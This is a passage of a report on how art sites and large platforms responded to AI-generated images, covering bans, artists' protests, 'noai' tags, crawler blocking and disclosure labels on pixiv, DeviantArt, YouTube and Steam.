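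About 57% of the AI rules concerned images or art, but among subreddits with AI rules, more were about celebrities (18%) than about art (13%). Moderators of the celebrity subreddits mostly wanted to keep out faked photographs of the celebrity, and they often treated AI as another kind of Photoshop. Other rules covered text from ChatGPT, which did not yet exist when Fur Affinity acted. The data were first collected ten months after the bans of September 2022, so they cannot show how many subreddits acted in that first wave.

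A more basic limit is that counting rules misses unwritten norms. Lloyd and colleagues read only each subreddit's listed rules, not its discussions or what its moderators removed. In September 2022 the moderators of r/Dune were already deleting AI images without having announced a ban, so a count taken then would probably have missed them. The researchers' earlier interviews with moderators suggest that communities tend to write rules after problems arise. A small group whose members agree about AI may never need one. The subreddits without an AI rule in 2024 therefore include some where nobody minded AI images and others where members already understood that they shouldn't post them.

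## What did artists' protests win from the sites that kept AI images?

Protests by artists persuaded two companies to drop new image generators within three days. One was Celsys, which makes the drawing program Clip Studio Paint, and the other hosted art. DeviantArt kept its generator but changed a default setting on the day of the launch. ArtStation gave artists an optional tag asking AI developers not to train on their work, and made the tag the default almost four years later. None of the three companies that hosted art banned AI images.

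| | What the company did | Main concession at the time | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeviantArt | Launched DreamUp, 11 November 2022 | Opted all work out of AI datasets, same day | DreamUp |
| Clip Studio Paint | Announced a built-in generator, 29 November 2022 | Cancelled it, three days later | The option of a less objectionable one |
| ArtStation | Let AI images onto its homepage, December 2022 | Optional NoAI tag, three days into the protest | AI images |
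| Lofter | Opened a profile-picture generator, 6 March 2023 | Restricted it the next day, then removed it on 8 March | AI images, if not posted as original work |

### DeviantArt's DreamUp

DeviantArt's DreamUp ran on Stable Diffusion. According to the site's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*, members without a paid subscription got five free prompts and subscribers got between 50 and 300, after which they paid for each one. AI images were already common on the site. DeviantArt's chief executive told Popular Science that uploads tagged as AI images had risen 1,000% in four months (*DeviantArt's AI image generator aims to give more power to artists*, 2022).

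Reports differ on when DreamUp launched. Artnet News' *DeviantArt's New A.I. Generator Angers Artists* gives 9 November, but DeviantArt's tweet introducing DreamUp is dated 11 November, as reproduced in Know Your Meme's *DeviantArt Users Irate As Site Introduces AI Art Generator 'DreamUp'* (2022).

DeviantArt had anticipated some objections. It automatically labelled DreamUp pictures when members posted them, and members had to tag any artist they had named in the prompt. Viewers could choose to see fewer AI images. Artists could apply to have their names blocked in DreamUp prompts, but staff reviewed each application, which Creative Bloq reported took 10 days.

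DeviantArt's default for AI training caused most of the anger. Artists had to opt each picture out of other companies' AI datasets separately, and some had thousands. The illustrator Nicholas Kole threatened to deactivate his account unless DeviantArt let him opt out his whole gallery at once. In less than 12 hours, the company gave way and marked every picture on the site as not authorised for AI datasets.

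Several news reports said DreamUp itself would draw on members' galleries. DeviantArt denied this, and the box artists had to tick concerned datasets compiled by others. But Stable Diffusion's developers had already trained it on pictures from the open web, including some from DeviantArt, so the new default did not satisfy many critics. Ian Fey, an artist who deactivated his account, told Artnet News that art was "already scraped into it". Artists who spoke to Dazed called the change "meaningless".

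DeviantArt kept DreamUp, its image generator. Its marketing chief told Popular Science that building a generator from scratch would take years and do nothing for artists in the meantime. Some members responded by posting less. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) measured this effect.

### How the "noai" tag works

DeviantArt had introduced its opt-out tag at the launch, so the protesters won only the change to the default. ArtStation adopted the same kind of tag five weeks later.

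DeviantArt's *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* describes two new instructions for crawlers, the automated programs that copy pages for search engines and datasets. DeviantArt put the first, "noimageai", in the robots meta tag of the page around a picture. Browsers do not display this tag, and site owners already used it to ask search engines not to list a page. When a crawler downloaded the picture file on its own, DeviantArt's server sent the second instruction, "noai", in the HTTP header, a short block of information that accompanies the file. Under the site's updated terms of service, anyone training a model on DeviantArt material had to leave out anything marked with either instruction.

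Neither instruction stops a download. The server still delivers the picture, and the crawler's developer decides whether to check for the tag and whether to obey it. The terms of service add a legal threat, but developers who have never opened an account can argue that they never agreed to the terms. Artnet News pointed out that AI companies took a broad view of what the law let them collect, and that DeviantArt could not force them to comply without suing. The tag also came too late for pictures already in a dataset, and it does not cover copies that other people have posted elsewhere.

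DeviantArt invited other sites to use the tag and hoped it would become a standard, but its marketing chief said that "we can only control what happens on DeviantArt".

### Clip Studio Paint's cancelled generator

Celsys, a Japanese company, faced the same objections 18 days later. Its program Clip Studio Paint, used to draw illustrations, comics and animation, has more than 20 million users. On 29 November, in *Clip Studio Paint to include experimental image generator palette in Winter Update* (2022), Celsys announced that the next version would include a generator running on Stable Diffusion.

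Celsys's plan was fairly cautious. It had given the model no user data and intended to discontinue the feature after the next major version came out. It would publish the prompts and results in an anonymous archive, and it warned users that it could not guarantee the images wouldn't infringe other people's rights. It also planned to survey artists anonymously, but only after releasing the feature.

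Users objected straight away, and on 2 December Celsys cancelled the feature and apologised. Celsys' *Clip Studio Paint will no longer implement an image generator function* (2022) lists the complaints that the company took seriously. Many resembled those on DeviantArt, such as the objection that artists' work was used without their opting in. Others were specific to a drawing program. Some users feared that people would assume anything made in Clip Studio Paint was AI-generated, which would hurt even those who never used the generator. Others wanted Celsys to work on existing features first.

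Celsys released the update on 6 December with more than 50 other changes and no generator. This was the most complete win of the four, but Celsys promised only to avoid generators "that present this kind of concern", so it could still add one trained on pictures whose makers had agreed. Celsys also did not repeat in its apology an earlier promise to research ways for artists to prove that a work was theirs.

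### ArtStation and the "No AI" images

ArtStation mattered to artists differently because studios use it to find people to hire. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had owned the site since 2021. In early December 2022, AI images began to appear on ArtStation's homepage beside the portfolios of professional illustrators.

Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022) traces the protest to a costume designer, Imogen Chayes, who posted illustrator Alexander Nanitchkov's image of a red prohibition sign over the letters "AI". Kole, who had complained to DeviantArt a month earlier, saw Chayes's post slipping down the page while an AI image stayed near the top. On Tuesday 13 December he posted the same image and invited others on Twitter to join in. By Wednesday thousands had, and their copies filled ArtStation's trending page.

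Some protesters wanted ArtStation to ban AI images, while others would have accepted compulsory labels. ArtStation agreed to neither. In a reply quoted in 80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the "No to AI-Generated Images" Protest*, it said that its guidelines did not prohibit the use of AI and that it encouraged users to be open about their process. It promised separate tags for commercial AI training and non-commercial research, so that artists could allow one and refuse the other.

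On 16 December 2022, ArtStation released a tag for projects. Its *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) explains that the tag placed a "NoAI" instruction in a project's page, much as DeviantArt's did, and that new terms of service barred companies from training image generators on tagged work.

PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) reported that artists had to apply the tag to their works one by one. ArtStation's page also describes a setting that tagged all of an artist's current and future projects. The page's screenshot of the tag for individual projects is timestamped 11.50 a.m. on 16 December, and its screenshot of the account-wide setting is timestamped 5.19 p.m. the same day. PetaPixel's description may therefore have been true for a few hours, and ArtStation may have added the account-wide setting after hearing complaints about tagging works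 individually. Artists still had to know about the tag and switch it on.

ArtStation explained why it had not applied the tag to artists' work by default. It did not want to be a "gatekeeper" whose terms held back AI research and business. It said that an artist who left the tag off was neither allowing nor forbidding AI training, and that copyright law would settle the matter. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, made the same argument on Twitter over the Christmas holiday, as Carter (2022) reports in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform*. He said a default ban would rule out uses that American law might permit as fair use, which does not require the copyright owner's permission. He also denied that Epic had a financial stake in any AI developer.

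Sweeney had a point. A site's terms can forbid things that copyright does not, and if Epic had turned the tag on by default, it would have been doing so on behalf of artists who had not asked. But few people change default settings, and an artist who had stopped checking an old portfolio would never hear of the tag. Nanitchkov wanted it on for everyone. Sweeney and Nanitchkov disagreed about what a company should assume when an artist has said nothing, and DeviantArt had just assumed the opposite of what Epic did.

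Meanwhile ArtStation was taking the protest images down. Artists responded with new ones captioned "Round Two, You're Not Listening", according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*. ArtStation confirmed to users that it was removing posts that broke its terms of service but did not specify which term. Carter thought it might be the rule against "spam and other bulk messages". Thousands of copies of one picture do fit that description. Even so, it looked bad for a site to clear away pictures by its own members while leaving up the AI images they were protesting about. Some artists cancelled their paid subscriptions, and others drew protest pictures subtle enough to get past the filter, as The Mary Sue's *'Enough'* recounts. (The same article says that ArtStation had begun to tag work automatically on 22 December, but Sweeney was still defending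 the opposite policy days later.)

By 9 February 2023, ArtStation users could hide work labelled as AI-made from the homepage, search results and the site's shops. ArtStation's *AI Filters* (2023) also describes extending the NoAI tag to products for sale. The filter addressed one of the protesters' complaints, as long as people labelled the AI images they posted.

### Lofter's profile pictures

Lofter, owned by the Chinese technology company NetEase, had 13 million creators, many of them fan artists. On 6 March 2023 it opened a generator that turned keywords into profile pictures. A test version was called "Old Pigeon Drawing Machine", according to *China's Largest Fanart Platform LOFTER Faces Creator Backlash* (Li, 2023). Lofter said the same day that the training data came from open sources, not from its members' work, and that nobody could use the pictures commercially.

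Artists took the protest image from ArtStation and covered the site's AI drawing section with it. RADII's *Creatives in China Are Pissed About Lofter's A.I. Art Generator* reports that a related hashtag on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, drew about 90 million views in under six hours. Some illustrators announced they were deleting their accounts.

Lofter first tried to save the tool by restricting it. On 7 March it stopped users from downloading or publishing the pictures and offered 10,000 yuan (about $1,440) for each work that the generator copied. Most of the protesters objected to any use of their art in training, but to claim the money an artist would have had to show that a particular picture reproduced a particular work. Lofter's assurance about open sources did not help much either, since a dataset that anyone can download may still be full of artists' pictures.

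Lofter took the generator offline on 8 March and apologised on 10 March. It apologised again on 16 March, saying that a rule against presenting AI images as original work was in force and that it had processed 1,148 infringement complaints, though not all of them were necessarily about AI. It also promised a separate section for AI images, but there is no public sign that the section ever opened.

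The protest image spread to a third site in the summer of 2023, when illustrators on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, used it against an image generator called Trik AI. In private messages seen by Sixth Tone and reported in *Xiaohongshu Accused of Using Users' Artwork to Train Its AI*, the company apologised to one illustrator for training on his work but insisted that it had taken the pictures from open sources, not from his account.

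### Why two companies gave up their generators

The two companies that dropped their generators had little to lose. Celsys had not yet released its palette, and Lofter said its tool was not meant to make money. But DreamUp gave people a reason to buy DeviantArt subscriptions. Many DeviantArt members were also already posting AI images, whereas nearly all Clip Studio Paint users draw. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of revenue from that of the audience.

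ArtStation had no generator to withdraw. To ban AI images as the protesters wanted, it would have had to decide repeatedly which uploads involved AI and how much AI was too much. A tag needed only some code and a new paragraph in the terms of service. In all four cases, the quick concessions took little work, although Celsys and Lofter also suffered some embarrassment.

### An artist who refused the labels

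Some artists who disliked image generators did not want to label their own work either. The illustrator and comic artist David Revoy began adding #HumanArt and then #HumanMade to his posts because people were accusing him of using AI. When he asked his followers on Mastodon, a social network, which was better, 55% of 954 voters chose #HumanMade and 30% chose #HumanArt. He explains in *Artificial Inteligence* that his followers' comments persuaded him to use neither.

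Revoy's main reason was that a hashtag marking a picture as human-made also shows AI companies where to find good training material, and he did not want to sort pictures for them. He also thought that people using generators should be the ones to label their work, though he did not expect them to, because they could avoid hostile comments by keeping quiet. His further reason for turning down #NoAI was that he did not object to neural networks as such and thought some future generators, trained on ethically collected data, might be good tools.

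Revoy was writing about visible hashtags, but his first argument also applies to the hidden tag. A developer willing to ignore "noai" could use it to find work that artists care about. The argument is weaker when a site tags everything by default, as DeviantArt did, because the tag then appears on AI images too and doesn't indicate who made a picture.

Revoy also doubted that anything he did now would make much difference. Hundreds of his pictures were already in the datasets, and other people had copied them to wallpaper sites and forums where he had no control over them.

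### What became of the tags

There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers obeyed "noai", but there is more about robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should stay away from. Crawlers can ignore it too, so it is a reasonable guide to how they treat voluntary requests. In a study that UC San Diego describes, crawlers from big companies generally respected robots.txt. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was the only one that the researchers could clearly show did not. Many others claimed to comply, but the researchers could not verify it. Most of the crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not comply.

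These results may make "noai" look more effective than it is. The robots.txt file is decades old, and any crawler can read it before visiting a page. "Noai" came from one art site, and a crawler finds it only after requesting the page or picture.

Site owners have since turned to blocking. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. At the time of the robots.txt study, only 5.7% of the sites using Cloudflare had switched on its option to block AI bots. In July 2026, the company split this option into three, so that owners can set different rules for search engine crawlers, crawlers that collect training data, and "agents", which act for a person in real time, according to Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026). For sites that join from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks training crawlers and agents by default on pages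 with advertisements. Patreon, where fans pay artists by subscription, has also begun blocking crawlers before their requests reach its site, according to 404 Media.

Blocking is stronger than a tag because the crawler never receives the picture. But it works only on crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise, and it doesn't affect pictures that developers already have. European copyright law gives some opt-outs legal force, but "noai" is still a request.

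ArtStation now applies its NoAI tag to every project, old and new, by default, as the protesters of December 2022 had asked. Its new owner, the 3D model company KitBash, switched the tag on about three weeks after its purchase of the site from Epic was announced on 10 August 2026. "Artists should not have to opt in to ask us to safeguard their work," the company wrote in an announcement quoted in 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*. ArtStation is also working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers, while letting search engines in so that recruiters can still find portfolios. It concedes that no measure can make public pictures impossible to scrape.

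ArtStation's new owners have not banned AI images. They admit that labels and filters have failed to stop such images from burying other work, and they have promised better tools without saying when. One artist asked on X why the site did not simply ban them, arguing that a ban would make human artists easier to find and save the company trouble. ArtStation replied that it was still working out "how to handle complex workflows without hurting artists", which Creative Bloq noted did not answer the question.

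## How did disclosing the use of AI become a rule?

People first disclosed their use of AI as a courtesy, or just to help others find their pictures. In 2021, enthusiasts tagged their pictures with the program's name, and Jason Allen later wrote "via Midjourney" on his Colorado State Fair entry before the fair had any rule about disclosure. By mid-2023, pixiv and DeviantArt both required a label on AI-generated work, and pixiv could add the label itself if an uploader left it off.

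YouTube, TikTok, Meta and the game store Steam now have disclosure rules too. Except for Steam's, these rules mostly cover realistic material that could fool someone, so people can usually post a fantasy drawing without a label. This difference makes it hard to say how much the big companies borrowed from the art sites.

### From a request to a label the site adds

In October 2022, pixiv introduced a tick box for labelling AI-generated work, along with a filter and separate rankings. It worded the announcement as an offer, writing that the option "allows you to specify" whether AI had made a work, and asked people to tick "Yes" if their work met the definition.

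By 31 May 2023, pixiv required disclosure. The company wrote in its new guidelines that AI-generated work "must be labeled", whatever software or process the maker had used (pixiv, 2023). It presented this as a restatement of its earlier announcements and help pages, but its power to label a work when the uploader had not seems to have been new. It could do so at its own discretion, provided it could "objectively judge" from the work's "usage status" that AI had generated it. It did not explain what "usage status" meant.

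In October, pixiv relied on uploaders to say whether they had used AI, but from May it could overrule them. Pixiv said it had added to the rules after observing how people used its services, which probably means that some uploaders were not ticking the box.

In November 2022 DeviantArt began labelling pictures from its own generator, DreamUp, which required no judgement about how they had been made. In June 2023 it extended the label to work made with other AI tools. According to a copy of the announcement on a blog, m0derntimez's *New Label Requirement for AI Artwork* (2023), the submission page included a compulsory question about AI tools, and answering yes put the words "Created using AI tools" on the work. The page kept a member's last answer as the default, which saved time but made it easy to leave a wrong answer in place. Members could also label their older work in bulk, though it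 was not clear from the announcement that they had to.

DeviantArt called its label for AI images "a popular community request", though not everyone on the site had wanted it. According to RightsTech's *DeviantArt's Decision to Label AI Images Sparks Vicious Debate Among Artists* (2023), the label affected more than 75 million users.

The company also built a detector into its new browsing filter, so that people who chose to see less AI art would also see fewer unlabelled AI images. DeviantArt said the detector informed the filter but did not label anyone's picture. Uploaders who did not disclose their use of AI could therefore pass as human artists to most visitors, while their images were hidden from people who used the filter. DeviantArt expected the filter to improve as more members labelled their work, so it depended partly on members' honesty.

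### What counts as AI-generated?

In 2022, an illustrator who drew a knight by hand and used an image generator for the forest behind him would have had to mention the AI forest on Newgrounds. Pixiv would not have required a label for the same picture, because AI had not carried out "all or most" of the process.

DeviantArt's answer is less clear. It defined AI art as work made entirely with AI tools or consisting "primarily of AI-generated components", and it exempted a picture if the main focus was the artist's own and the AI part was "small" and "insignificant". The knight is the main focus, so the picture does not seem to be primarily AI, but a forest that fills two-thirds of the canvas is not small. DeviantArt's example of an exempt picture was a digital painting of a person with an insignificant AI element in the background, which fits a lantern or a distant bird better than a whole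 forest. The company recommended mentioning any use of AI in the description, which was probably the safest course for this illustrator.

In November 2022 DeviantArt's marketing chief, Liat Gurwicz, gave almost exactly this example as a reason not to ban AI images. She told Gizmodo (*DeviantArt Has a Plan to Keep Its Users' Art Somewhat Safe*, 2022) that a ban would force the site to be "the judge" of a piece with an AI background and the rest drawn by hand. A compulsory label requires the same judgement, but the uploader makes it first, and a mistake results in a wrong label instead of a deleted picture.

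The definitions also differ when the illustrator generates the knight first and then repaints him for ten hours. DeviantArt listed "an AI-generated portrait photo that you touched up" among the works that needed a label. Pixiv's test was how much of the process used AI, so a person who did most of the work by repainting could argue that the picture no longer counted as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later pixiv help page, which gives the example of a work made from prompts and posted "with little to no editing". The trouble with pixiv's test is that usually only the maker knows how much of the process was AI.

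Other companies have different rules. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, for people who sell stock pictures through Adobe, require a label when AI tools in Photoshop or Illustrator changed or added a "primary subject". An AI-generated forest behind a knight would probably not need one. Fur Affinity's later rule bars AI backgrounds altogether, so the illustrator could not post the picture there at all.

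### Why many people kept quiet

The most obvious reason not to disclose was that some sites would remove the picture. On a subreddit with a ban, a caption disclosing the use of AI gave moderators all the evidence they needed, while a picture without one might get through. Lloyd and colleagues counted far more bans than disclosure rules on Reddit.

Even where AI images were welcome, labeling an image as AI-made could make people admire its maker less. Psychologists have tested this by showing people the same pictures with different labels. In the first experiment of *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each rated 28 images, in a range of styles, on qualities such as skill, complexity, emotion and how expensive they looked. The researchers told each person that 14 of the images, chosen at random, were AI-made and the other 14 human-made, so differences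 between the pictures themselves should average out.

On average, people rated an image 0.18 points lower when it had the AI label (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.25). The gap was small but fairly consistent, at about half of its standard deviation across participants (d = 0.51). If the gaps follow a bell curve, roughly seven people in ten gave lower ratings to pictures labelled as AI. The drop was 0.30 points for skill and largest, at 0.45 points, for how expensive the picture looked, so people hoping to sell their work had the most reason not to disclose that they used AI.

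Other experiments had similar results. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022) showed all participants the same AI-generated audiovisual piece and told half of them that a human had made it. Those who thought the artist was an AI rated the piece as lower in quality and less moving. A second experiment with a piece of music had the same result. In *Humans versus AI*, Chiarella and colleagues showed people two abstract paintings, both by humans. People tended to prefer whichever one the researchers had labelled as human-made.

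Part of the reason may be that people value effort. *Humans versus AI* also describes work by Chamberlain and colleagues, whose participants rated human art above AI art but were less harsh after watching videos of robots physically making pictures. This fits the complaint of r/Dune's moderators that AI images were "low-effort content", although the effort in the videos was the robots'.

People who hid their use of AI avoided this penalty, and most viewers could not spot AI images by eye. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, participants could not reliably tell AI images from human ones, and they preferred the images that AI had in fact made. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that without labels, people tend to credit the works they like to humans, whatever the source. It is not clear whether people think a human made a picture because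 they like it, or like it because they think a human made it. Either way, an attractive AI picture with no label is likely to be credited to a human.

These were mostly ratings by people with nothing at stake, and *Beauty Is Human* has no data on purchases. A member of r/midjourney loses nothing by naming the program, since everyone there uses it. The wording of a disclosure may also matter. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, finds that compulsory disclosure can have mixed effects, and that creators who disclose limited or assistive use of AI can come across as innovative and authentic. It suggests separate tags for AI-assisted and AI-generated work. On pixiv and DeviantArt, the illustrator with the knight got either the same label as someone who had typed one prompt or no label.

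Sites could try to change the balance with penalties. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this mathematically. Each creator chooses to avoid AI, use it secretly or use it openly, and the platform sets a penalty for those it catches hiding it. In the typical result, all three groups exist at once. A higher penalty deters concealment but can also drive away AI work that the platform's audience values, so the best penalty for the platform can be high, moderate or zero. That may help explain why pixiv's remedy for a missing label was to add one, though pixiv did not explain it that way.

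### Declared and suspected AI images on Reddit

If disclosing AI use had drawbacks for the people who did it, one would expect them to do it less as hostility grew. Matatov and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, from 57 art subreddits, of which 24 banned AI images and 33 had no rule about them. They left out r/aiArt because they wanted to study general art communities.

The researchers searched image and video posts and their comments, up to the end of 2023, for 68 words and phrases connected with AI images. A language model then sorted the matches. It counted a post as declared if its author said or implied that AI had made the image, and as suspected if another user did. The researchers checked the model against samples of 100 texts they had labelled by hand. It was right about 93% of post titles, 82% of comments by the post's author and 84% of other people's comments. The figure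 for titles is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the most common answer would have scored 87%.

Researchers found 5,998 posts declared as AI-generated and 4,375 suspected of being so, with 576 in both groups. Together, these posts made up only 0.49% of image posts in 2022 and 2023, whether or not the subreddit banned AI.

The number of posts declaring the use of AI began to rise in early 2022, peaked in August and then fell. One account made 602 of these posts between January and May, about a tenth of the total, but the pattern remains when that account is excluded. The number of posts suspected of using AI rose sharply only around August, and it stayed high for longer. In about 87% of the suspected posts, the author had not mentioned AI before a commenter did. Some of those authors had not used AI, and the study did not try to establish which ones.

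Declared posts may have fallen because people lost interest in posting AI images, moderators removed more of them, or posters stopped admitting to them. Matatov and colleagues lean towards growing reluctance to disclose AI use as an important cause. The timing offers some support, since AI images were booming on pixiv in November 2022 while declared posts on Reddit were falling. But pixiv has different users, and NovelAI had just released a generator that suited their taste.

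Newcomers had a particular reason to be reluctant to disclose AI use. The researchers looked at people whose first image post in a subreddit was a declared AI image and checked whether they posted there again at least a month later. In subreddits that banned AI, 8.6% did, compared with 23.5% of all newcomers who posted images. In subreddits with no AI rule, the figures were 17.8% and 18.7%. Disclosure seemed to drive newcomers away only where AI was banned, though people who ignore a ban may also be less committed to begin with.

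Attitudes toward AI worsened even in subreddits without a ban. There, the share of negative comments among those that suspected AI rose from 28% in early 2023 to 51% by the end of the year. In subreddits with a ban, it rose from 39% to 42%. Posts declared as AI in subreddits without a rule also received a smaller proportion of upvotes in early 2023 than a year before.

These data leave out people who successfully hid their use of AI, which is a serious gap for a study of disclosure. Matatov and colleagues also did not know when each subreddit introduced its ban, so they could not compare the months before and after. Some of the declared posts in the banning subreddits probably date from before the bans.

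### Disclosure on the large platforms

Gao and colleagues studied the rules of 40 popular social media platforms, from Facebook and TikTok to DeviantArt and pixiv. Between April and June 2025 they used a program to collect 2,518 pages mentioning AI from the platforms' policies, help centres and official blogs. They then read the 431 relevant passages. Twenty-seven platforms had explicit rules about AI-generated content, and 18 dealt with disclosure or labelling.

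The researchers found two main reasons for requiring disclosure. Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads), YouTube, TikTok and Vimeo wanted to prevent people from mistaking realistic AI content for real content. DeviantArt, pixiv and Medium, a site for essays, wanted to separate machine-made work from human work, whether or not it was realistic. OnlyFans and Pixabay required disclosure of all AI-generated content, while Behance and Flickr only encouraged it.

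In its 2024 help page, YouTube told creators to disclose "meaningfully altered" or synthetic content when it seemed realistic. The current version, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, requires them to disclose a realistic scene of a tornado approaching a real city if that never happened. It exempts a scene of someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world, even if AI made every frame, as well as beauty filters, colour changes and AI-written scripts. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose may lose their videos or their place in the programme that pays them.

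The knight and a fake disaster picture come out quite differently under these rules.

| Where it appears | Hand-drawn knight, AI forest | Realistic AI picture of a flood in a real city |
|---|---|---|
| Newgrounds, 2022 | Allowed if the artist notes the AI part | Banned from the Art Portal |
| pixiv | No label | Label |
| DeviantArt | Unclear | Label |
| YouTube, in a video | No label | Label |
| Steam, in a game | Declare | Declare |

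YouTube later moved to automatic labelling, as pixiv had. It began labelling videos in 2024 on the basis of what creators told it. YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that from May it would label videos itself when its systems detected significant photorealistic AI use that the creator had not declared. It also moved the label from the description to just below the player, or onto the picture in short videos. Creators can correct most wrong labels, but they cannot remove labels from videos made with YouTube's own AI tools or videos whose metadata shows that AI made all of them.

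Such metadata is now the main way that platforms recognise AI content. Many commercial generators attach an invisible record of a picture's origin to the file, often using the C2PA standard, and nine of the platforms that Gao and colleagues studied looked for these markers. Meta relied on them heavily, labelling the AI images that its systems detected rather than requiring users to label them. Its help page covers content "created or modified" with AI, so Meta could label the picture of the knight if the file still had the forest's marker.

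This method does little about people who run an open model at home, since nothing obliges them to attach a marker. Gao and colleagues also cite a study in which platforms often failed to label files that did have the standard markers. Platforms can also wrongly label files as AI-generated, and in 2025 only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal.

Steam's rule is closer to those of the art sites, because it covers unrealistic work. Valve, which owns Steam, was stricter about games that used AI until January 2024, when it began allowing most of them if developers disclosed the AI, according to WN Hub's *Valve has made minor adjustments to its AI disclosure requirements*. Valve rewrote the disclosure form in January 2026. The new form, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, covers AI content that "ships with your game, and is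 consumed by players", such as artwork, sound and translation. Developers do not have to declare AI tools that only saved them time, such as coding assistants, as Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules* explains. Valve's test is whether AI content reaches the player, which is easier to apply than pixiv's test of how much of the process used AI.

CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) analyzes 63,600 games and reports that developers disclosed AI content in 1.7% of those released in January 2024 and 49.9% of those released in October 2026. The share was lower, at about a fifth, among demos at a Steam festival in June 2026 (Washenko, *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*, 2026). These counts have the same weakness as those from Reddit, since they mix how many people used AI with how many were willing to say so. Still,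 disclosure rose on Steam and fell in the art subreddits. One likely reason is that Valve asks about AI on a form developers must complete to sell their games, and an honest answer does not usually get a game removed.

Tim Sweeney of Epic Games, which runs a store that competes with Steam, says disclosure still puts developers at a disadvantage. He called it a "Scarlet Letter of AI", after the badge of shame in Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel, and said it made success "much, much, much harder" (quoted in Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). The label experiments suggest he is right that disclosure hurts developers, but they can't measure how many sales a developer loses.

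### Did the large platforms copy the art sites?

Pixiv had a definition, a box at upload and a visible label in October 2022, well before YouTube had the same three. Both companies later gave themselves the power to add the label. But a company that wants disclosure and cannot reliably detect AI has few options besides asking the uploader, so YouTube could easily have arrived at a tick box without looking at pixiv.

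The art sites' lead is also less clear than it might seem. Google, which owns YouTube, announced a plan to label AI images in May 2023, the month before DeviantArt's rule, and the European Union was soon urging other large platforms to do the same, according to RightsTech.

The reasons given for these rules suggest a concern with deception. YouTube's help page justifies its rule on the grounds that viewers want to know whether what they see is "real". TikTok tells users to report undisclosed AI content in the same category as deepfakes and manipulated media, and Reddit requires labels on political adverts that contain AI content. Gao and colleagues trace official concern about AI content back to deepfakes. Some American states were legislating against deepfakes from 2019, before the first Newgrounds ban.

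A company's exemptions are better evidence of where its rule came from than its stated reasons, because it can claim any motive. DeviantArt exempts a picture with a small AI element because it is still mainly a person's work. YouTube exempts the unicorn because nobody will think it is real, even if no person drew any part of it. Pixiv would require a label on a picture of that unicorn. If YouTube had taken its rule from the art sites, it would probably have kept the part that mattered most to artists, which was whether a person made the work.

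None of this rules out some influence. Gao and colleagues recorded the rules at one moment and did not study how companies wrote them. Showing influence would take evidence such as an internal memo that discussed pixiv or a policy employee's account of learning from it. Valve may be the most likely to have borrowed from art communities, since its rule covers ordinary artwork, but its published explanation concerns players and does not mention those communities.

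YouTube has recently moved closer to the art sites in one respect. Its 2024 page listed three kinds of content to disclose, all of them realistic depictions of people, places or events. The current page adds AI-generated music when it is the main focus of the video. In October 2026 YouTube also began identifying AI-generated music on its music service and in its main app (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*). A song does not usually mislead anyone about an event, so the music rule is about who made the work.

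## How did communities catch undisclosed AI images, and what happened when they were wrong?

In late December 2022, Ben Moran, a digital artist in Vietnam, posted a picture on r/Art, a subreddit with 22 million members. The moderators removed it under their rule against AI art and banned Moran. They were wrong, because Moran had painted it in Photoshop.

The picture, *A Muse in Warzone*, shows the heroine of a series of fantasy novels. Moran's studio made it as a possible cover for one of them, and Telangana Today's *Artist banned from r/Art because mods thought they used AI* (2023) dates the novelist's request to late July 2022. According to Artnet News, a colleague began the picture and Moran reworked it over about a month. Moran said it took about 100 hours.

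Moran appealed, offering the moderators the Photoshop file and linking to a portfolio on DeviantArt. One of them replied, "I don't believe you," in an exchange quoted in Vice's *'I Don't Believe You'*. The moderator added that the design looked so much like AI that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it, and advised Moran to "find a different style".

The file could probably have shown whether Moran had used AI, but it was no help against the complaint that the painting looked like AI art. The rule, as quoted in Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*, was "No 'AI' art, ever", which does not prohibit art that only resembles AI art. Moran's painterly fantasy style was popular long before 2022, which is one reason generators produced so much of it. Work in the styles that AI had learned best was therefore the easiest to mistake for AI art.

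Moran tweeted the exchange on 27 December. Other artists reposted the picture in protest, and some Reddit users said the moderators had temporarily muted them for speaking out. Outsiders also flooded the subreddit, and about a week later the moderators closed it to the public for most of a day. Another moderator told Vice that volunteers sometimes "say things in the heat of the moment", but that reversing course would let trolls run the community.

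Moran showed BuzzFeed News sketches as well as Photoshop files, according to PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated*. The ban stayed in place. Under r/Art's rules, moderators had "final discretion" and could remove a post even if it broke no rule.

### What moderators looked for

Other moderators were more careful. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 volunteer Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, all from communities that restricted AI content. Together they ran more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million members. Most dealt mainly with text, but a few ran picture communities such as r/itookapicture, for photography, and r/museum.

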